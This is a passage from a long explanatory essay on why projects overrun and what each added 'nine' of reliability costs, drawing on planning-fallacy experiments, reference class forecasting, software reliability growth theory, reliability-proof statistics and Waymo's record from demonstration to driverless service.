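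Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, plotted Landmark's records for 121 completed projects and 882 estimates in The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021). The upper edge of his plot narrows like a cone, but he points out that arithmetic forces it to. An estimate of a project's total length can't sensibly be shorter than the time already spent. If a fraction f of the eventual time has passed, the estimate must be at least f times the actual total, so the ratio of actual to estimated time can't exceed 1/f, even if the managers have learned nothing. Halfway through, a project can take at most twice its current estimate, and at 90 percent it can take at most 1.11 times.

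The same bound means that Little's constant range can't apply to estimates of a project's total length right up to the end, though it could apply to estimates of the time remaining. Suppose a project will take 100 days and its manager always expects the rest to take half as long as it will. On day 50 she predicts a total of 75 days, so the ratio of actual to predicted length is 1.33. On day 90 she predicts 95 days, and the ratio is 1.05. Her forecasts of the total get more accurate, but she still underestimates the time remaining by a factor of two.

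Jones could calculate how far along each project had been only because it had since finished. When 90 percent of a project's time has passed, the time remaining is by definition a ninth of the time spent. A manager in the middle of a project doesn't know the final date, so they rely on tasks completed, lines written or money spent. Cargill's second 90 percent can appear only when one of those measures is misleading. Landmark's data also omits cancelled projects, some of which may have been "nearly done".

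### How common late stalls are

Abdel-Hamid calls the syndrome pervasive in software, and Ford and Sterman say it is also common in construction and electronics, but none of them gives a rate. The largest set of progress records comes from the Dutch bank ING, where most projects last three to twelve months. Kula, Greuter and colleagues studied 4,040 ING projects by 270 teams in *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects using Delay Patterns* (2023). At each of ten milestones, they measured how much planned work a team had pushed into the next period, then grouped projects whose delays developed in similar ways.

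Kula and colleagues found four patterns of delay at ING, and in one of them teams stay on time until the last few milestones. Late trouble is therefore common enough there to form its own group, but projects also slip in other ways. The delays were fairly predictable. The average error of their forecasts fell from about 19 percent of a project's length at the early milestones to about 4 percent at the late ones, which suggests that a bank that tracks postponed work closely can usually see a delay coming. But the researchers excluded unfinished projects and those with extreme delays, so the worst stalls are probably missing from the data.

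The syndrome may be more common when a team turns a prototype into a product. Moore and Novak's *Modeling the Evolution of a Science Project in Software-Reliant System Acquisition Programs* (2013) draws on more than 100 assessments of government software programs by their employer, the Software Engineering Institute. It describes small experimental systems whose developers add features quickly and test little. The prototype impresses its users, and starting again would take too long, so the official program builds on the same code. The program then spends years finding inherited faults, some of them in the basic design. The evidence is a simulation and the experience of people whom agencies call in when programs are in trouble, so the account remains a hypothesis. Still, it resembles what roboticists say about demonstrations more closely than anything in the records of finished projects does.

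A prototype can also help a team find mistakes early. The Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) covers 4,271 tasks at Kultrix, a small software studio in Ukraine, where estimates matched the time taken unusually well. The studio's owner credits clickable prototypes, which his developers build cheaply with an AI coding agent and clients check before the real work starts. This is one company's explanation of its own success, but Cooper also recommended early checks. One of his clients began testing much earlier, which raised its testing costs but significantly reduced the total time and cost of its projects.

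A more direct test of the last-tenth claim may soon be possible. In 2026 the Software Excellence Alliance released records of 1,211 software projects, with start and end times for 679,904 tasks. The first analysis on The Shape of Code covers the projects' size, staffing and length. Someone could use the same records to measure how long the last tenth of each project's tasks took, but would also have to work out which earlier tasks had really been finished.

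## Experiments on how people predict completion times

Much of the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's optimism about how soon they will finish their own work, comes from experiments in which psychologists ask people to predict when they will finish a small task of their own, then check when they do. These experiments avoid a problem with project records, which rarely show whether a low estimate was an honest mistake. A firm may have bid low to win the contract, or a client may have changed the scope halfway through.

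### Kahneman and Tversky's explanation

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) traced the planning fallacy to the information people use. Someone estimating how long a building will take can consider its design, its suppliers and the order of the work, or can look at how long similar buildings took. Most people imagine the steps of their own project and add up the times.

A building project finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, unusual weather or other problems. Each problem is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. But if there are ten independent problems, each with a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent.

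Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate completion times even when they are penalized for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. They also doubted that adding a safety margin would help much, because people don't adjust far enough from their original number. Psychologists call this anchoring. Jørgensen and Grimstad later tested it by having software professionals estimate the same task, after telling some of them what the client expected and instructing them to ignore it. The median estimate was 300 hours when the client expected 800, 60 hours when the client expected 4, and 160 hours when the professionals heard no expectation.

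### Students predicting their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, first studied 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honors theses. On average, the students predicted that they would hand in their theses in 33.9 days, or in 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took an average of 55.5 days. Only 30 percent finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

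The thesis writers took 1.64 times as long as they expected, even though their theses were nearly done. Their predictions were still informative, since the students who expected to take longer usually did (correlation 0.77). Buehler and colleagues then ran four more studies with shorter tasks.

| Task and predictor | Predicted days | Actual days | Ratio | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
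| Honors thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 30% |
| Academic project planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37% |
| Other project planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 43% |
| School assignment, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 44% |
| Computer tutorial, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29% |
| Tutorial, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.19 | 38% |
| Tutorial, after linking past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 60% |
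| Tutorial, predicted by other students | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.80 | 68% |

The two ratios of 1.84 are close to the 1.8 in Cargill's joke, but they measure the days until a task was finished, including time spent on classes, jobs and procrastination. The computer tutorial took only about an hour, yet students finished it almost a week after making their prediction. A student could therefore estimate the work correctly and still predict the wrong date.

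Deadlines explain much of the delay. In the study of everyday projects, students with an external deadline expected on average to finish in 5.9 days, but they took 11.0 and had 12.9 before the deadline. Their finishing dates closely followed the deadlines, but their predictions hardly did.

Buehler and colleagues recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they predicted completion times. About 74 percent of the students' thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans that went well, and only 7 percent were about past experience. Most of the students could remember being late before, but they attributed their own lateness to causes that were more temporary and more specific to one project than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. A temporary cause, such as a broken printer, gives little reason to expect the next project to be late.

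The tutorial experiment tested whether remembering the past would help people predict more accurately. One group described how close to the deadline they usually finished, then made a prediction with that in mind, but their predictions were still too optimistic. Another group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen. Their average prediction was almost exactly right.

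But their individual predictions were no better. Ignoring direction, the average error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had no prompting. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out those of the students who remained too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect may not have depended on memory, since imagining a slower scenario might have produced it too.

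### Predicting other people's work

In the last study, 123 new students each predicted when one of the unprompted students would finish the tutorial. These observers knew the student's deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also read the student's plans, some read the student's record with past assignments, and some read both.

The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. The observers overestimated by slightly more than the students underestimated, and were no more accurate. Even the observers who read only the plans predicted 8.0 days. They were about four times as likely as the students to mention something that might go wrong.

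If a robot maker says its own product will be ready in two years, these experiments give a reason to expect it later. They give no such reason to extend an independent analyst's two-year forecast, which may already allow for delay. Doubling the analyst's forecast could count the same delay twice.

Outsiders can also be too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues expected this whenever a task goes worse than the person's earlier ones. Staats, Milkman and Fox found a different cause in 2012, when they asked teams to predict the total time their members would spend building a Lego model. Four-person teams predicted 30 minutes and took 53. Students from another university, predicting for the same teams, expected about 22 minutes. These students thought about the benefits of extra people and overlooked the time spent coordinating. An outsider who doesn't know where the difficulties lie may predict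 less accurately than the people doing the work.

### Short tasks, large tasks and the way people ask

The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long work will take, is not universal. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed experiments and field studies of people predicting completion times. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in the engineering and management literature, but not in the psychology literature. Part of the difference is probably that laboratory tasks are usually short and rarely involve unexpected problems. Among software projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun was about 20 percent. The review also separates predictions of working hours from predictions of delivery dates, which many researchers had mixed together.

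Motives can also lengthen or shorten people's predictions. Restaurant staff tend to overestimate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers don't complain about being seated early. In 1997, Byram offered some people money for folding paper quickly. They predicted faster times than an unpaid group but folded no faster.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that chance alone can produce a pattern many people believe in, that small tasks take less time than predicted and large ones take more. Suppose ten programmers each do the same job, with an estimate of 100 hours. Some are lucky and take 80 hours, and others take 130. If a researcher sorts the jobs by actual hours, the "large" jobs all ran over and the "small" ones all came in under, although the job was the same every time. Sorting by estimated hours can create the reverse pattern. Roy and Christenfeld avoided this problem by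 setting the task size themselves, giving people stacks of paper to count. People still made more optimistic predictions for the larger stacks, so some of the effect appears to be real, at least for small tasks.

The wording of the question also affects the prediction. Students given five minutes to read predicted they would finish four pages, while students given 30 minutes predicted only ten. Similarly, IT professionals thought they could complete about a fifth of a project in 20 hours, which implies a total of 100 hours, but only half of it in 100 hours, which implies 200. People therefore tend to be more optimistic when asked how much a team can finish by Friday than when asked how long the work will take.

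Breaking a task into parts usually raises the total estimate, which helps only if the original estimate was too low. In one experiment with office work, people's predictions for a whole set of tasks were 2 to 5 percent too high, and when they predicted the tasks separately, the totals were 9 to 10 percent too high. In another, predictions for the whole set were 13 to 26 percent too low, and the totals of separate predictions were 0 to 8 percent too low. People can also forget to include a part.

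Even a complete list of tasks can give a total that is too low. For example, a project might have 20 tasks, each with an 80 percent chance of taking one day and a 20 percent chance of taking five. A planner who adds up the most likely times gets 20 days. But each task takes 1.8 days on average, so the project should take about 36 days. That is 1.8 times the plan, the same as Cargill's ratio, even though the planner was right about the most likely time for every task. A smaller overrun of this kind occurred in an IT project with 443 recorded tasks. More of the estimates were too high than too low, yet the tasks took 15 percent more hours in total than planned.

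### How reference class forecasting works

Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting the planning fallacy with what forecasters now call reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases and finds out how their outcomes were distributed. She then makes her own estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before, and moves her estimate towards the class average. The worse her past predictions, the further she moves:

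forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If she doesn't know ρ, Kahneman and Tversky suggest she estimate how often she could correctly predict which of two cases would turn out higher. If she would be right 80 percent of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6.

Suppose a manager has a ten-month plan and records of ten similar projects. Their overrun ratios were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5, an average of 1.5. She believes her project will finish on time, a ratio of 1.0, because her team is unusually experienced. If ρ is 0.6, her corrected ratio is 1.5 + 0.6 × (1.0 − 1.5), or 1.2, and she should expect the project to take 12 months. If ρ is only 0.2, she should expect 14 months.

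A simpler version ignores her opinion of the team and uses only the records. Half of the past projects had ratios of 1.25 or less, so 12.5 months gives her about an even chance. At the ratios of eight of the ten projects, hers would finish within 16 months, and at the ratios of nine, within 20. For this class of projects, doubling the plan, as the overrun claim suggests, would therefore be a cautious promise but a poor best guess. The average ratio of 1.5 also depends heavily on the one project that took 3.5 times as long as planned, and without it the average would be 1.28.

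A broad reference class may include many cases that have little in common with the new one, but narrowing it may leave too few cases to include the kind of outcome that will occur. Kahneman and Tversky suggest predicting a project's percentage overrun instead of its cost, because this makes it easier to compare projects that use quite different technologies. They also accept that some questions, such as when a cure for leukemia will be found, have almost no useful reference class.

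A forecaster should also give a range, and people tend to make it much too narrow. Connolly and Dean asked programming students for ranges that would contain the actual time in 98 percent of cases, but the ranges contained it in only 57 percent. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the range for the whole class of similar projects and multiplying its width by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With ρ at 0.6, the range shrinks by only a fifth, so knowing a good deal about a particular project still leaves most of the uncertainty.

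### Whether the method improves forecasts

When Kahneman and Tversky proposed their procedure, they said that nobody had evaluated it systematically. Since then, the evidence that it reduces bias has been stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, reports that the method had already reduced the planning fallacy in large infrastructure projects, but that nobody had tested it on personal projects.

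In Friesdorf's first two studies, 322 participants reported that on average they usually finished slightly later than they predicted, but knowing this didn't make their next prediction less optimistic. She then had 1,425 participants in four further studies go through a reference class procedure, which reduced the optimistic bias in three of the four studies. This fits the 1994 result that people have to connect their past to the task at hand. Buehler supervised the dissertation, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

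Estimates based on past data are not always more accurate than an expert's judgment. Jørgensen (2007), in *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort*, compared experts with formal estimation models across 16 studies, and the experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. A model can be based on many past projects and still leave out something important that an expert knows about the new one.

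The value of removing bias from a forecast depends on what the forecast is for. It does little for a student who needs to book a flight home after finishing her thesis, because she could still finish three weeks early or, just as likely, three weeks late. A government budgeting for 200 projects benefits much more, because the remaining errors on individual projects partly cancel out. Someone predicting when a whole industry will deliver what it promised is closer to the government's position, unless the same obstacle delays every company at once.

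### Software developers and their AI tools

A randomized trial in 2025 showed that experienced professionals can misjudge their own speed even after doing the work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI tools on each one.

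Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they predicted 76 minutes with it and later remembered about 80. The actual time was 119 minutes, almost 1.6 times what they predicted.

Outside experts, like the students who predicted for the Lego teams, were less accurate than the people doing the work. Economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent. Knowing what a tool can do in general evidently wasn't enough to predict how it would perform on code that the developers already knew extremely well.

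The developers' mistaken memories are also a problem for reference class forecasting. Someone who builds a reference class from people's memories may carry their optimism into the forecast, so recorded times are much safer to use. However, the trial was small and covered only one kind of work, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2 to 39 percent.

The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how AI affects developers now. METR began a second experiment later that year and published early results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, although the range of uncertainty for both estimates included a slowdown. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to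 do without AI. This removed some of the work where they expected AI to help most.

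## What reliability theory says each further cut in failures costs

According to the per-nine claim, each tenfold cut in failures takes about as much work as the one before. Records of budgets and finish dates can't test this, but software reliability engineers have studied a very similar question since the early 1970s. Their answer depends on whether work is measured in repairs or in running time. In a large program with many faults, each nine takes about the same number of repairs, but the program's total running time has to grow tenfold for engineers to find those faults.

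### How programs improve as engineers fix them

A fault is a mistake in a program, and a failure is what happens when running the program triggers that mistake. Engineers run the program until it fails, trace the fault, repair it and start again. Reliability growth models estimate or predict how much a system's reliability improves with testing, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). Their usual input is how long the program ran between failures. No single model is accurate for every program, so *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends applying several to the same failure data and learning which predictions to trust.

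They give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and the model's estimate of the average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures had grown less than fourfold. If that trend continued, cutting the failure rate tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, would take about 80 times as much testing.

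Littlewood and Strigini have consistently seen diminishing returns like these in their work. Some faults cause failures far more often than others, and engineers tend to find those first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one improves reliability less.

### Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

The best-known evidence that faults differ this much is a 1984 study of IBM software by the company's E. N. Adams. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) reports that every major IBM product showed the same pattern. In stable releases, some faults caused a failure every 18 months and others less than once in 5,000 years. One 18-month fault causes as many failures as 3,300 of the 5,000-year kind.

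More than half of the faults caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. Engineers could therefore remove over 60 percent of the faults yet reduce the failure rate by less than 3 percent. A manager who measured progress by the share of faults repaired would think the job was more than half done, though customers would notice no difference.

Such rare faults appear only when many people run the same software. If 5,000 machines run all year, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of running time will cause about one failure a year among them.

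### Why a nine takes ten times the operation

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains how a program with such varied faults becomes more reliable. The derivation starts with a single fault that causes failures at a rate of r per hour. The chance that it causes none in t hours is e^(−rt). If engineers repair the fault the first time it causes a failure, this is also the chance that the fault is still there after t hours, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is then r × e^(−rt).

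Now suppose the program has many faults, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many cause a failure every 10 to 100 hours as every 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on. The density of faults at rate r is then k/r, where k is a constant that depends on the number of faults. The failure rate of the whole program is the integral of this density times r × e^(−rt) over all values of r. The two r's cancel, leaving k times the integral of e^(−rt), which is k/t.

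The failure rate is therefore inversely proportional to total operating time, so cutting it tenfold requires ten times the previous total. Engineers find k × ln 10, or about 2.3k, faults during each tenfold reduction.

The table shows a program that starts with 60 faults, ten in each of six groups. Fractions of a fault are averages over many such programs.

| Each fault causes a failure every | Faults left after 1,000 hours | Their failures per million hours | Faults left after 10,000 hours | Their failures per million hours |
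|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 hours | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 3.7 | 3,679 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 hours | 9.0 | 905 | 3.7 | 368 |
| 100,000 hours | 9.9 | 99 | 9.0 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 10.0 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| All | 32.6 | about 4,700 | 22.6 | about 470 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, the engineers repair ten faults and the failure rate falls by a factor of ten. The next tenfold reduction will take another ten repairs, but 90,000 more hours. At any point, most failures come from faults that typically cause a failure about once in the time the program has already run. Engineers have already found nearly all the faults that cause failures more often, and the rarer ones still cause few failures.

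Real faults may not be spread this evenly. Brady and his co-authors argue that a large system will come to look as if they were, because testing removes the frequent faults and the very rare ones never appear. They also checked Adams's measurements and found that the spread was close to even among the rarer faults, but that among the more frequent ones, the number of faults roughly tripled with each tenfold drop in their rate. If faults roughly triple in this way, the same sum gives a failure rate that falls with the square root of operating time, so each further nine takes a hundred times as much operation. The command and control system's figure of 80 is fairly close to that, though one system is too few to prove much.

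A small program can improve much faster. If it has only one fault, or a few that cause failures equally often, the expected failure rate falls exponentially, and each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of hours.

### How ten times the operation can take the same number of months

If a program's total operating time doubles every d months, it grows tenfold in log₂10 × d months, or about 3.3d. Each nine then takes the same amount of calendar time, even though it needs ten times as much operating time as the last. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies a nine every 20 to 30 months, which corresponds to operating time that doubles every six to nine months. Rodney Brooks's ten years per nine would match a doubling every three years.

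If operation doesn't grow, each further nine takes ten times as long as the last. A fleet of constant size that reaches some failure rate after one year needs nine more years to cut that rate tenfold, and another 90 to cut it tenfold again. Some technologists reported this tenfold version to The Technium. So people who say that every nine takes constant work and people who say that it takes ten times as much may be describing the same process, with one group counting repairs or months and the other counting hours of operation.

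The difference is very large in an example from Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study from the early 1990s. The study uses data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The chance of failure per input was 0.98 after one repair and 0.00077 after six. On a line fitted to the logarithms of these figures, each repair cuts the failure rate about fourfold, which works out to 1.6 repairs per nine. This appears to support the per-nine claim strongly.

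Butler and Finelli then extended the line to the reliability that airliner control systems need. The program would get there after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of running the program at its normal speed. The line also fits the data only loosely. Most of the improvement came from the early repairs, and the last three cut the failure rate by a factor of only 3.4 in total. At that pace, a tenfold cut would take more than five repairs.

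Each further nine therefore takes the same calendar time only if operation keeps growing. Customers can supply that growth if the product is already useful enough to sell. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes the related argument that self-driving cars will improve faster if companies put them on the road before they are nearly flawless. A company whose product isn't yet safe or useful enough for customers must pay for the running time itself. Once nearly everyone who wants the product has it, operation stops doubling and each nine takes longer.

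The formula also leaves out the engineers' time. If each added nine of reliability takes ten repairs, each nine takes the same amount of work only if rare faults are as easy to diagnose and fix as common ones.

### A limit on how bad the failure rate can be

Nobody knows in advance how often each fault in a new program will cause a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found a limit on the program's failure rate that holds whatever those frequencies are. If a program starts with N faults and has run for T hours, its expected failure rate is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

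The proof again uses the fact that one fault contributes r × e^(−rT) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is small if r is high, because engineers have probably found the fault, and also if r is low, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is largest when r is 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so N faults contribute at most N/(eT) in total.

For the program in the table, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 hours is about 22,000 failures per million hours, nearly five times the expected rate. The limit falls tenfold whenever total operation grows tenfold, so a program can't keep improving more slowly than that forever. The command and control system was improving more slowly, but its failure rate at the end of the record was high enough to imply at least 190 original faults. Testers had seen 130 failures by then. If the system started with 190 faults, each further nine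 would take at most ten times as much total testing.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, point out that the limit applies to the average over many possible outcomes. A single fault of the worst kind still has a 37 percent chance of remaining after T hours. The limit also requires an estimate of N, and it is wrong if the program has more faults than estimated.

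### What makes the cost of a nine go up

If repairs can fail, so that a fault has to cause d failures before someone fixes it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). When d is three, every level of reliability takes three times as long to reach, but each further nine still multiplies the required operating time by ten.

A repair can introduce a new fault that causes failures more often than the old one did, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. Brady and colleagues are less worried, because developers can rerun automated tests after every change and quickly catch new faults in the parts those tests cover.

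New features have a similar effect. If half of a program has run for a million hours and a new half that started out equally faulty has run for a thousand, the new half causes 99.9 percent of the failures. A company that keeps adding code may therefore see little overall improvement even if it repairs faults as fast as ever.

A change in how people use the program can also undo earlier gains in reliability. After 10,000 hours of operation, the program in the table fails about once in 2,100 hours, but it still contains more than a third of its original faults. Those faults rarely cause failures only because of the way people have used the program so far. Brady and colleagues say that a new tester who takes over a well-tested program often finds several important bugs quite quickly. Moving a robot to another warehouse or a car to another city can expose remaining faults in much the same way.

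It's less clear how well this applies to machine learning, because the theory assumes that engineers can remove one fault without affecting the others. When they retrain a neural network to correct a mistake, they adjust the same numbers that produce its correct behavior, so they may create new mistakes. But retraining on one failure may also correct many similar ones, which would make the network improve faster than the theory predicts. The 1/t result is a reasonable first guess for such systems, but only measurements can show whether they follow it.

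### Why it is harder to prove reliability than to achieve it

Some complex software has turned out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches in the US, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, better than five nines, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using them for years. A company that wants to prove such reliability before selling its product has to do additional work, which also grows tenfold with each nine.

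Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a system has had no failures in n trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule follows because the probability that a system with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3.

At this level of confidence, a robot that succeeds ten times in a row in a demonstration could still have a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Showing 90 percent reliability takes 29 successes in a row, 99 percent takes about 300, and the 99.999 percent that Fortune says home robots need takes about 300,000.

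*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

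Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Derek Jones, who analyzes software data, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. By his calculation, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in under six months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. He is right that the number of years depends almost entirely on the size of the fleet, but the number of miles required stays the same. A fleet that large would also mean testing the cars on the public before anyone had proved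 them safe.

Even with many copies running at once, testing would take too long to show that an aircraft system is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. The requirement isn't absurd, because under a similar standard Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10 percent for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

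They also asked how much confidence a perfect test record justifies. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. For the same odds over a billion hours, that person would first need to see it run for a billion hours without failing, unless they already had good reason to trust it.

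Bishop and Bloomfield show that if there is a 90 percent chance that a program has no dangerous faults, its chance of running safely is at least 90 percent, however long it runs. But it is hard to justify that much confidence that a program has no dangerous faults, particularly if the software is complex.

Testing has become cheaper since the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that fast computers can now simulate very long tests. That leaves doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers can detect a wrong one. They also say they never set a fixed limit on what people can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

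Strigini defended the 275-million-mile argument in the exchange with Jones, but agreed that its assumptions are normally wrong. The argument is valid only if the car and its surroundings don't change, and it leaves out everything engineers know about the car except its mileage. He and his colleagues have since worked out how much a record of safe driving should add to people's existing confidence, and how to allow for a change in the car or its use. Strong claims are still hard to prove with their methods. A company that updates its driving software every few months can count the old version's miles only as far as it has good reason to think the new version is at least as safe.

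## Self-driving cars from first demonstration to driverless service

Self-driving cars have the fullest public record of any machine's progress from first demonstration to everyday service. As Karpathy noted in the Patel interview, Carnegie Mellon University had a vehicle that could drive itself along roads in 1986. Google started its project in 2009. According to Arnoud, its cars had completed ten routes by 2010, including narrow two-way roads beside cliffs in the Santa Cruz Mountains, busy highways, toll plazas and Lombard Street in San Francisco.

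In November 2017 the company, by then called Waymo, began running some cars near Phoenix without a safety driver, the employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over. The first passengers were members of the team. Waymo opened driverless rides around Phoenix to the public in October 2020 and dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in June 2024.

The service then grew quickly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo announced 500,000 in March 2026, but according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, it was still saying "over half a million" in mid-November. Waymo (2025) had expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026.

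*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the cars were operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026. Bloomberg's fleet estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars in the ten largest fleets, a third of them in San Francisco.

Independent evidence shows that the cars have a good safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles in four cities, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

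According to Waymo's own data, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 95 percent figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Both comparisons apply only to the kind of driving Waymo does, which according to Quartz (2026) is exclusively on urban roads the company has already mapped.

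### How long it took depends on the finish line

Someone could reasonably call the project finished at several points. The table shows the time to each from the start of 2009 and, for comparison, from the Carnegie Mellon vehicle.

| What "done" could mean | Date | Years since 2009 | Years since 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 100-mile routes completed | 2010 | About 1 | 24 |
| Rides with nobody in the driver's seat | November 2017 | 9 | 31 |
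| Driverless rides open to the public around Phoenix | October 2020 | 12 | 34 |
| Driverless rides open to anyone in San Francisco | June 2024 | 15 | 38 |
| Service in 15 US cities | October 2026 | 18 | 40 |
| A profitable service, or one that covers most of the country | Not yet | More than 18 | More than 40 |

Waymo brought the finish line closer by serving limited areas and employing remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck.

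If the 2010 routes mark the 90 percent point, Arnoud's ratio gives a finish around 2019, close to the public opening in Phoenix. Cargill's version gives about 2011, which is far too early unless the demonstration itself counts as the finish.

But if the 90 percent point was November 2017, Cargill's rule puts the finish in autumn 2026, when Waymo reached its fifteenth city. The two rules differ ninefold on how long the last 10 percent takes, yet both match a real milestone, so the dates can't show which is right.

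The overrun claim is even harder to test. Google kept the project secret until late 2010 and published no schedule, so the outcome can only be compared with later forecasts, such as project leader Chris Urmson's hope in 2015 that his son would never need a driving license.

### Counting the nines

The per-nine claim requires a failure rate, and several are available. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports two of the rates in the next table, which come from California's regulator and cover July to September 2026. The two injury rates come from Waymo's national data. The last column divides the 18 years since 2009 by the number of nines, as if the project had started with none.

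| What counts as a failure | Miles between failures | Nines per mile | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop for remote help | 204 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Any collision, however minor | 167,000 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| A crash that injures someone | 1.5 million | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| A crash with a serious injury or a death | 90 million | 8.0 | 2.3 |

Karpathy recalls that each nine of reliability took 20 to 30 months at Tesla, which fits how quickly the rate of serious crashes has improved. Rodney Brooks's figure of ten years per nine is closest to the improvement in the rate of stops for remote help. They may disagree about the speed of progress partly because they have different failures in mind.

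The first row of the table isn't directly comparable with the 2010 demonstration, which looks better because the cars drove 100 miles at a time on their own. In 2010 the team could count a route as completed after one good run, with a driver ready at the wheel. Today's cars drive in whatever traffic they meet, and one that stops to request help may be working as designed.

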